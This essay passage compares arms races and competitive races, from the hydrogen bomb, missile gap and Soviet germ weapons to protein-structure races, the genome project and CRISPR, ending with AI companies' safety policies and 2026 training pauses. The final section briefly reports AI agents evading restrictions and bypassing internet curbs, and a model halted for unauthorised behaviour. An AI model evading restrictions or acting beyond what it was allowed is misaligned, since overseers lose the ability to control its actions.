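American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. The CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Several American scientists and officials then called for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would draw its energy from nuclear fusion. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission told the president that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

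The Americans knew very little about Soviet work on a Super and did not know whether they could build one themselves. As late as August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) called it impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists advising the commission, met on 29 and 30 October with Robert Oppenheimer in the chair. All eight members present opposed a crash programme, but for different reasons:

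- Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought that nobody should ever build the weapon. The danger to mankind would "wholly outweigh any military advantage", they wrote in the *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. They hoped that American restraint would set an example.
- Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

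Neither group assumed that the Soviet Union would hold back. The majority argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could answer a Soviet Super with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that the Americans could probably detect a Soviet test. If they were right, the United States could have detected a broken pledge and survived it, and Jervis thought a state in that position could wait and see what its rival does.

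President Truman decided otherwise. His public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) said that he had to make sure the country could defend itself "against any possible aggressor", and that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. By one later account, he asked his advisers in private only whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he saw no choice. The committee had already granted that the Russians might succeed, but it disagreed with him about how much a Soviet lead would matter.

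The physicist Herbert York, who became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952, later examined how waiting would have affected the United States. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, compared the dates of the two programmes. The United States tested a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 used some fusion but reached only about 400 kilotons, less than the largest American bomb without fusion. The first true Soviet Super followed in November 1955. If the United States had waited for the 1953 test and then taken the same 33 months it actually took, it would have had a Super in about May 1956, half a year after the Soviet Union. It would have had a far larger stock of atomic bombs in the meantime. York concluded that the committee's advice had been sound.

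His calculation shows that the United States could have afforded to wait, but not that waiting would have prevented the race. Soviet physicists were studying fusion weapons before Truman made his decision. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the two sides were not in a stag hunt, because the Soviets would have gone ahead anyway.

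### The missile gap

The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, described earlier, grew out of a series of official forecasts. *Missile gap*, an encyclopaedia article, gives the first two:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes, first ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
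| February 1960 | 35 on launchers in mid-1960, 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers; the Air Force thought about 50 in mid-1961 |
| **Number found** | **4** |

In August 1958, analysts estimated what Soviet industry could produce, much as the Admiralty in 1909 had counted what German yards could build. In February 1960, analysts also worked from what they thought a Soviet planner would need to attack American forces, and assumed that he could learn enough about those forces from open sources (CIA, 1960). In a later estimate that year, published by the Office of the Historian, analysts conceded that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing missiles. They could not positively identify any operational launching site apart from the test range.

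Better evidence arrived in the summer of 1961 from Corona spy satellites and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who passed documents to the West. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, it took time to affect the estimates because it clashed so badly with expectations. The Air Force's intelligence chief resisted the new evidence longest. In his dissent to the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), he treated the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign that it had many missiles.

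The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) admits that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It attributes the crisis to the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights made on analysts, politicians and the public from the summer of 1957. The agency was defending its own record, but the dates partly support its account because the alarm over Sputnik came before the first of these forecasts.

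President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the claim that the United States trailed the Soviet Union in missiles, sped up American missile programmes in early 1961. By that September his government knew the United States was ahead, but the build-up continued, and by 1967 the country had 1,054 intercontinental missiles.

### Soviet germ weapons

In the last case, the United States really had stopped. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the country announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons but changed its position in 1971, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

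The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme into the largest in the world. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, one of the programme's senior managers, reports stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas reach this conclusion in their history of the Soviet programme, which the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief by spreading false stories about a secret American programme. Alibek held this belief until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no such programme.

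The belief can explain only part of what happened. The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, so it already had laboratories, a budget and people whose careers depended on it. The treaty also had no inspection system. Destroying stocks in public was, in Kydd's terms, a weak signal that did little to reassure a suspicious rival, because a cheating government could have done the same and carried on in secret. The United States still had its nuclear weapons, so giving up germ weapons did not leave it exposed.

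### Threats that forecasters underestimated

The naval scare, the German bomb and the missile gap suggest that fear makes governments exaggerate threats. After 1961 many American critics of the arms race treated this as a general rule. They argued that planners always assumed the worst and built to meet it, which forced the Soviet Union to respond.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter checked the rule against the record. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, collected all 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the US defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 to 1972 that could be checked by mid-1972. Most gave a high and a low figure. The low figure never exceeded the number that the Soviet Union actually deployed, and even the high figure reached it only nine times. The midpoints compare as follows:

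| | Intercontinental missiles | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Midpoint too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average midpoint, as a share of the actual number | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% |

These shares overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because many of the missiles were already in place or under construction when they made their predictions. Wohlstetter therefore estimated how well they had predicted the additions alone. The Soviet Union added about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the midpoints implied, and twice as many submarine missiles.

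Even the missile gap involved errors in both directions. The Americans overestimated the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States and underestimated the number of medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. For 1963, the two errors roughly cancelled out.

Wohlstetter gives two main reasons for the underestimates. First, forecasters were embarrassed by the missile gap and erred in the opposite direction. Second, many Americans thought that a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. In March 1963 the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying even to match American numbers. The number of operational Soviet launchers later rose from 340 to 720 in a single year, and the defence secretary still expected the build-up to slow.

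The 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They come from two defence secretaries and concern one rival's build-up, so a single wrong assumption could have made most of them wrong. Wohlstetter also counted missiles and bombers rather than warheads, although the United States was starting to put several warheads on each missile. The errors later changed direction again. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that by the mid-1970s some Americans projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what those missiles could do.

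Exaggerated threats do not always speed up a race, since a side that expects to be outmatched may give up, as in some of the models. Wohlstetter points out that Robert McNamara, defence secretary until 1968, used this argument against a large missile-defence system. Underestimating a threat can encourage ambitious projects that better information would have shown to be futile.

### Interests at home

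A government may also build weapons for reasons that have little to do with its rival. In 1908 the shipyard in Danzig wanted to keep its workers and Tirpitz wanted a lower price, but the British saw signs of a secret challenge to their navy.

The people who supplied the evidence had interests too. H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British gun factory, told the Admiralty in 1906 that Krupp was expanding, and his firm stood to gain if the navy took him seriously. Seligmann found that the Admiralty noticed this and asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". It trusted Dawson of Vickers, although Vickers also stood to gain from new orders. The US Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and was responsible for most American missiles.

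Domestic politics can also slow a race. Wohlstetter cites a 1958 study according to which the Soviet Union might need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West might then need half a million. At the prices of the time, that many missiles would have cost more than the United States produced in a year. Other demands on the budget would have stopped the buildup long before that point. American spending on strategic weapons fell steadily after 1961, during what most people called an arms race.

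The political scientist Colin Gray partly agreed with him. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), Gray wrote that the term "misleads as much as it informs" when applied to the superpowers. But he thought the popular belief in a race was not unreasonable, because each country saw the other as its main adversary and followed the other's weapons programmes almost desperately. States can watch each other that closely without matching each other's spending from year to year.

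### Agreements that held

Some rivals managed to limit their weapons. In 1909 the British government said it had tried and failed to agree on reductions with Germany. A few years later Churchill, who by then ran the navy, told Parliament that the two governments now more or less agreed on the relative size of their fleets for the next three or four years. The Spectator reported that he called this a coincidence of opinion and not a bargain. Britain and Germany still went to war in 1914.

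The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships, allowing Britain and the United States equal amounts and Japan three fifths as much. It also required all three to scrap ships. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave. In the meantime, the navies competed in cruisers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted 30 years.

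Battleships take years to build in well-known shipyards, and satellites can see the large radars that missile defences need, whereas a germ-weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory. The contrast between limits on those weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention fits the models in which pacing or a joint stop depends on how quickly each side sees what the other is doing. But states also find it easiest to give up weapons that they do not much want. Missile defences worked poorly in 1972, so both superpowers gave up less than the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggests. The treaty's survival is therefore weak evidence that they would have kept a limit on a weapon they expected to bring victory.

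### Do arms races lead to war?

Between the world wars, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations of the same form, one for each side. The yearly change in a side's spending is *ky* − *ax* + *g*, where *x* is its own spending, *y* is the rival's, *k* is how strongly it reacts to the rival, *a* is how much the burden of its own spending holds it back, and *g* is a fixed grievance.

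Suppose that both sides have a burden coefficient *a* of 0.3 and a grievance term *g* of 10. If the reaction coefficient *k* is 0.2, spending settles at 100 each, because at that level the burden exactly offsets the reaction and the grievance. If *k* is 0.4, each side reacts more strongly than its burden restrains it, and spending grows without limit. The equations describe how spending can spiral, but not how it could lead to war. Wohlstetter complained that Richardson's successors had not explained this convincingly either.

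In 1979 Michael Wallace tested whether disputes between great powers were more likely to end in war after an arms race. For each of 99 serious disputes, he multiplied the smoothed growth rates of the two sides' military spending, so that only a rapid build-up on both sides gave a high score. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 (82%) ended in war, compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

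Critics objected to his list of disputes and to his index. A world war appears many times in such a list because each pair of opposing powers counts as a separate dispute. If, for illustration, 16 of the 23 wars were pairs of states in the two world wars, counting each world war once would leave nine wars in 14 disputes, or 64%. That is still far above 4%, but it comes from half as many cases, two of them the world wars. The definition of a race matters at least as much. Using a different measure and sample, Paul Diehl found in 1983 that only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that most wars began without one.

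Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the disagreement by using measures from Diehl and another critic, Michael Horn, in one analysis. She concluded that build-ups do make escalation more likely. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that an association does not show whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. For example, a dispute over a province may lead two states both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl also called for longer-term studies.

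The largest arms race of the twentieth century, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a war between them, perhaps because of nuclear weapons. A sample that gives more weight to the years after 1945 therefore makes races look safer. Studies that start from disputes omit any build-up that deters a rival so well that no dispute arises, and when a build-up provokes a dispute, they do not count that as an effect of the build-up. Arlt judges that researchers still have not conclusively established whether arms races lead to war or to stable peace.

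### Reading motives from the record

Archives can show whether people believed what they said. Sir Alfred Winsloe, one of the admirals who ran the British navy, gave the figures 17 and 21 for German ships in a private letter to another officer, whom he had no reason to deceive. McKenna had made his name by opposing military spending and risked his career by demanding eight ships. Seligmann treats both as evidence that the Admiralty was sincere, but he allows that some of the admirals, though sincere, may have read into the reports the hostility they already expected.

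Accounts from memory are less reliable. The summary of an interview with Rotblat in Digital Commonwealth says he left the Manhattan Project because the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended, which differs slightly from the reason he gave in his own account. At a security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said that his committee's opposition to the hydrogen bomb had not been unqualified or permanent. Under questioning, he admitted signing a statement that said "We believe a super bomb should never be produced", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

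Governments also contain people with different beliefs. In 1990, when Alibek brought the Soviet foreign ministry a draft denying a British and American complaint about germ weapons, the deputy minister told him he knew that nothing in the draft was true. The claim that "the Soviet Union believed that the Americans were cheating" may therefore be true of the programme's managers but not of the diplomats who defended it.

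How a government acts after its view of a rival changes is better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. Britain built its four extra ships after McKenna had amended his forecast, the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had ended, and the United States kept producing missiles after officials had stopped believing in a missile gap. This is evidence that fear of a particular rival was not the only motive. It cannot show that the programmes would have started without that fear, because by then they had acquired budgets, staff and new purposes.

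Famous cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about the missile gap because the forecasts were so wrong, and few people study the occasions when a government estimated a rival correctly or decided not to respond. Five cases therefore can't show how often fear misleads governments. Wohlstetter avoided this problem by counting every forecast of a certain kind, but only for one country and one decade.

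Hindsight can also make a reasonable fear look like a mistake. The Germans gave up on an atomic bomb in 1942, but someone who put the chance of a German bomb at 10% in 1943 was not wrong merely because it never appeared, and might reasonably have raced to forestall it. York's calculation also depends on hindsight, since it uses the dates of Soviet tests, which nobody in Washington could have known in January 1950. To judge Truman's decision fairly, one would have to ask what would have followed if the Soviet Super had come in 1952, and how likely that seemed at the time.

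## Races between scientists and between firms

Historians have only a handful of weapons races to compare, but scientists often race to publish. In structural biology, they also leave a dated record of the quality of their work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses this record to measure how competition affects quality.

### The race to solve proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits a model of the atoms to the pattern of scattered X-rays. A team that fears a rival can save time by settling for a worse crystal or by modelling less carefully. Journals require teams to upload their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which also contains measurements of each structure's quality.

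To find out which proteins were likely to attract rivals, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure in its first three years. They used only facts known before anyone had solved the protein, such as its type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They call the predicted rank the project's "potential". Their index of quality combines three measures:

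- how fine a level of detail the X-ray data resolve
- how well the model fits data that the team had set aside as a test
- how many parts of the protein chain bend at implausible angles

In ordinary university and industry laboratories, proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were the subject of a close race about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for those at the 10th percentile. Teams also finished the high-potential proteins sooner and produced lower-quality work on them. Controlling for protein size reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so the gap could still exist because important proteins are harder to solve.

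A better check comes from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had less reason to care about being first. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, their work should have shown it just as strongly. Hill and Stein's estimates, which cover about 20,000 structures, imply these differences between high- and low-potential proteins:

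| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to upload | 2.5 months shorter | 2 months longer | about 4 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

A fall of 0.39 standard deviations would move an average structure to roughly the 35th percentile. Hill and Stein consider this a cautious estimate of competition's effect, because the genomics groups may have cared somewhat about priority too. Those groups also uploaded their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often wrote no paper. Speed therefore did not require poor work, but quality suffered when teams rushed the steps it depended on.

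The structures of proteins that turned out to be in a close race were no worse than others once Hill and Stein controlled for size, although teams finished them about five months sooner. This seems to contradict the main result. Their explanation is that scientists respond to the rivals they expect, while the archive records only the rivals who appeared. In a survey experiment that supports this, they told some structural biologists that another team was almost certainly working on the same project and others that it almost certainly wasn't. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of care.

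Unlike the AI race experiment, this experiment varied what people believed about their rivals. But it measured intentions rather than behavior, and only 309 of about 3,000 biologists answered. A larger survey of other fields, with 8,237 responses from nearly 100,000 requests, gave broadly similar results.

Low-quality structures matter most to drug designers, who need fine detail. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories do not meet one suggested resolution standard. Later teams recover roughly three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually have to start again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The higher figure includes every repeated structure, including more than 30,000 that did not improve quality. Even for the lower figure, they assume that nobody would have repeated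 the work without a race.

### What the losers lose

How much scientists should hurry depends on what they lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races in which at least two teams had uploaded the same structure before either result became public. They also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had finished a promising project and that a rival had then published first in the journal *Science*. The last column covers races that most resembled this scenario:

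| | What scientists expected | All projects or races | Most similar projects or races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Loser's chance of publishing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loser's shortfall in citations | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Scientists greatly overestimated both their chance of losing and how much losing would hurt them. If citations were all that mattered, and a ruined project earned none, the enmity in this race would be about 0.2, but scientists would behave as if it were 0.6. In the models of dangerous races, overestimating enmity would by itself make them cut more corners.

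Some of their pessimism may be reasonable. The archive shows a rival only if that team solved a nearly identical protein, but scientists may also worry about looser overlap with their work. Losing can also affect a career. Five years later, the losers were about 6% less likely to be uploading structures, and their later papers received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for scientists new to the field.

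Winning doesn't guarantee most of the credit either. When a little-known laboratory beat a prominent one, it received only 46% of their combined citations.

Some journals now try to reduce the penalty for losing a race to publish. *PLOS Biology*, for example, accepts papers that confirm or extend a recently published result. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) supports this idea with a model. When the model rewards only the first discovery, the practice of running small, unreliable studies spreads by imitation. A larger reward for second place weakens this effect. The windfall pledge in the model by Bova and colleagues similarly narrows the gap between winning and losing.

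### Celera and the public genome project

In May 1998 the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read all three billion letters of human DNA, gained a commercial rival. The public project planned to finish in 2005. The geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later named Celera, that would finish four years earlier and at much lower cost. The public project first mapped the genome and then read it segment by segment. Celera would instead break the whole genome into random fragments, read them with new machines and have computers piece them together. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the project, notes that scientists had used this method on a bacterium in 1995 but never on a genome as large as ours.

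The public scientists feared that a company would control access to the genome. They had agreed to release their data every day, while Celera planned to release its data every three months and build commercial databases. When they objected, Venter replied, "We do not have to release the data at all", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Their funding also looked less secure, because Congress could ask why taxpayers should pay for something a company would do sooner. At a hearing in June 1998, the geneticist Maynard Olson called Celera's untested plan "science by press release", as Seachrist reported for BioWorld. Venter promised at the same hearing that the company would make the sequence available, but in April 2000 The Washington Times reported that Celera would release nothing until its map was complete.

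Celera faced the opposite threat, because it could hardly sell what the public project gave away. But it could use the public data, while the public scientists couldn't see Celera's. *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* explains that Celera combined the public data with its own to assemble its genome. The public project's openness therefore helped its rival compete, whereas in Gan's model all laboratories publish.

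The public project responded by planning to release a less complete version first. Its scientists had initially dismissed Celera's product as, at best, a "rough draft" full of holes. Within months they announced their own "working draft" for the end of 2001, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. In early 1999 they moved the draft up again, to the spring of 2000. They kept their higher standard for the final version but now promised it for 2003.

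On 26 June 2000 Venter and Francis Collins, who led the public project, appeared together at the White House. Ari Patrinos, an official at the Department of Energy, had brokered the truce. The *White House Press Briefing* (2000) called the achievement the "first survey" of the genome, and neither side had a finished sequence. An *Editorial* (2000) in a genomics journal said it was hard to tell what a "draft" represented, since estimates of the number of human genes still differed by a factor of four.

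The race seems to have brought the sequence to scientists sooner, though nobody can say how fast the public project would have gone without Celera. According to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, the public project had read less than 15% of the genome in 11 years before Celera spurred it to expand. By June 2000 its draft covered more than 90%. Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule* reported at the time that the project's leaders credited their efficient pilot phase for the draft's early completion, while other researchers credited the race. The leaders had a reason to play down their rival, but sequencing machines had improved, and Perkin-Elmer sold them to both sides.

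The lower standard did less harm here than in structural biology. Hill and Stein distinguish rushed work that others can extend from rushed work that they have to redo. The draft genome was mostly work that others could extend. It had about 150,000 gaps, which the public project reduced to 341 by 2004 while keeping much of what it had already read. Celera's restrictions on the use of its data did more lasting harm. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that genes under those restrictions received 20% to 30% less later research and product development than comparable genes, even after the restrictions ended.

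### When biologists held back

Structural biologists once had a norm for avoiding races. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone. Hill and Stein think this norm was efficient, because the uncertain part of the work was over and a rival could do little except make the rest more rushed. The norm broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and teams became secretive.

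Biologists showed restraint for the sake of safety in 1974, soon after learning to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment whose likelihood of causing harm was unknown. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses.

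The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions. They would do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside, and would not do the most dangerous ones at all. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the scientists it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear.

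The rules became harder to uphold once the work had commercial value. In 1977 a San Francisco team competing to copy the rat insulin gene used a carrier for the DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had misunderstood the carrier's status. It destroyed the copies and repeated the work. The following year the company Genentech and its partners won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. They had built the gene chemically, which freed them from the strictest rules for natural human DNA. Meanwhile, the secret Soviet germ-weapons programme was adopting genetic engineering, and agreements among academic biologists could not restrain it.

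Forty years later, a cheap and precise method called CRISPR made it possible to edit the DNA of human embryos, making changes that later generations could inherit. In 2015 Berg and other veterans of Asilomar called for restraint. An international summit that December concluded it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. In 2017, however, the US National Academies said that trials might be permissible in future under strict conditions.

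In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed the birth of twin girls whom he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. He had little medical reason to do so, because doctors could already prevent a father from passing the virus to his children. He had hidden the project from most of his colleagues and relied on a forged ethics approval. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, but none of them made it public. He cited the National Academies' report in his defence and seems to have expected praise, but scientists condemned him almost unanimously. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

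His defection didn't start a race. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but officials opposed him, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy. By the third summit, in 2023, nobody else had reported an edited baby.

### Why restraint held or failed

The three cases differ in several ways at once:

| | Leaving crystals to their owners | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Heritable genome editing |
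|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could defect** | Few teams at first, many later | A small number of laboratories | Many laboratories with fertility expertise |
| **Could others see it?** | Yes, while teams announced their crystals | Usually, because scientists wanted to publish | Not until after a birth |
| **Shared norm** | Clear but informal | Clear, with leading scientists behind it | Strong, but with disputed exceptions |
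| **Who faced the danger** | Nobody directly | Researchers and the public | The children |
| **Reward for defecting** | Credit for the structure | A few months' lead and colleagues' anger | Fame for a first, or disgrace |

Biologists had strong reasons to keep to the 1974 pause. One who broke it would have risked her reputation, her funding and perhaps an infection in her own laboratory. One who kept to it while others cheated would have lost only a few months on a few kinds of experiment. The threshold formula for stag hunts therefore implies that biologists could hold back even if they seriously doubted that others would. Uncertainty about the danger also helped, because nobody could show that an experiment was safe enough to justify breaking the pause.

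He Jiankui's secrecy spared him the first of these consequences while it lasted, and the danger fell on others. Heritable editing can also happen if only one scientist breaks the norm against it, whereas a norm against rushing can survive a few people who ignore it.

Scientists may have given up these things partly because they weren't worth much. The pause postponed only a few experiments, and the rules came under pressure once insulin offered large profits. Heritable editing offers nothing new to most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease, because they can already avoid it by testing their embryos and choosing an unaffected one.

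How hard a side races seems to depend less on the size of the prize than on how much of it the side can gain by moving alone, and whether it can keep that gain. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of joining DNA in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and the patents eventually earned about $255 million. Biologists already had reason to think the technology was valuable, but they could pause because the delay applied to everyone and didn't decide who would own the results. Structural biologists race hard for much smaller prizes. A larger prize makes restraint harder mainly by raising what a side can gain by moving alone.

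There are too few cases to separate the effect of the size of the prize from the effects of the small number of laboratories and the strength of the norm. Heritable genome editing may provide a test. In 2025 start-ups such as Preventive and Manhattan Genomics were trying to develop it, while professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. If investors' money leads to births before scientists have settled the safety questions, the sceptic's explanation will look stronger.

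## What AI companies and governments have done under competition

Biologists could pause in 1974 partly because a few months' delay would not decide who owned the results. AI companies think a few months might decide a great deal, and at least two have written this concern into their safety policies. In 2026, those two companies also stopped some of their work. These events show how frontier developers behave when the stakes are real, though nobody designed them as an experiment.

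### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a dangerous model. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to relax these safeguards if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, judge that relaxing the safeguards would add little to the overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

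If anyone can already get a dangerous capability elsewhere, one company's safeguards prevent less harm and may still drive customers away. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's safety level is 0.8 on the scale used by Armstrong and colleagues, and a rival releases a system at 0.4. If the other conditions hold, the clause would allow OpenAI to drop to any level above 0.4, and a third company with a similar clause could then lower its own level. The clause is evidence that OpenAI planned for a careless rival, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards.

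In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, it will hold back a potentially catastrophic system only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*). Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

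OpenAI's exception depends on what a rival releases, while Anthropic's depends on how close the rival is. Anthropic's exception resembles the public-information case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can be only as safe as its margin allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company's promise to wait may seldom apply.

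In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had also given up the preparations that would make a pause possible. He worried that a company without a firm commitment to being able to stop might never seriously consider stopping. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, which counts against the strongest version of this worry. But the delay was voluntary, and the policy probably would not have required it.

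Rivalry may also have shortened safety tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, and testing time is a poor measure of test quality when the tools are improving.

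### What the companies held back in 2026

Developers train a large model in stages. In pre-training, it learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks in simulated environments and the training process rewards success. A company can interrupt either stage, or it can finish a model and then limit who uses it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did some of each:

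| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Stronger safeguards after an incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks for the environments | Better alignment and security after incidents |
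| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards | Agents had evaded restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | Unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | A "higher standard of safety" |

Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's broader September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI researchers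 had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the company halted it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The details of Anthropic's delay are the best known. The company moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. The delay did not affect the models customers already used, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

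Amodei announced other limits in the same essay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up. The company had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model, and it will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors.

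The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

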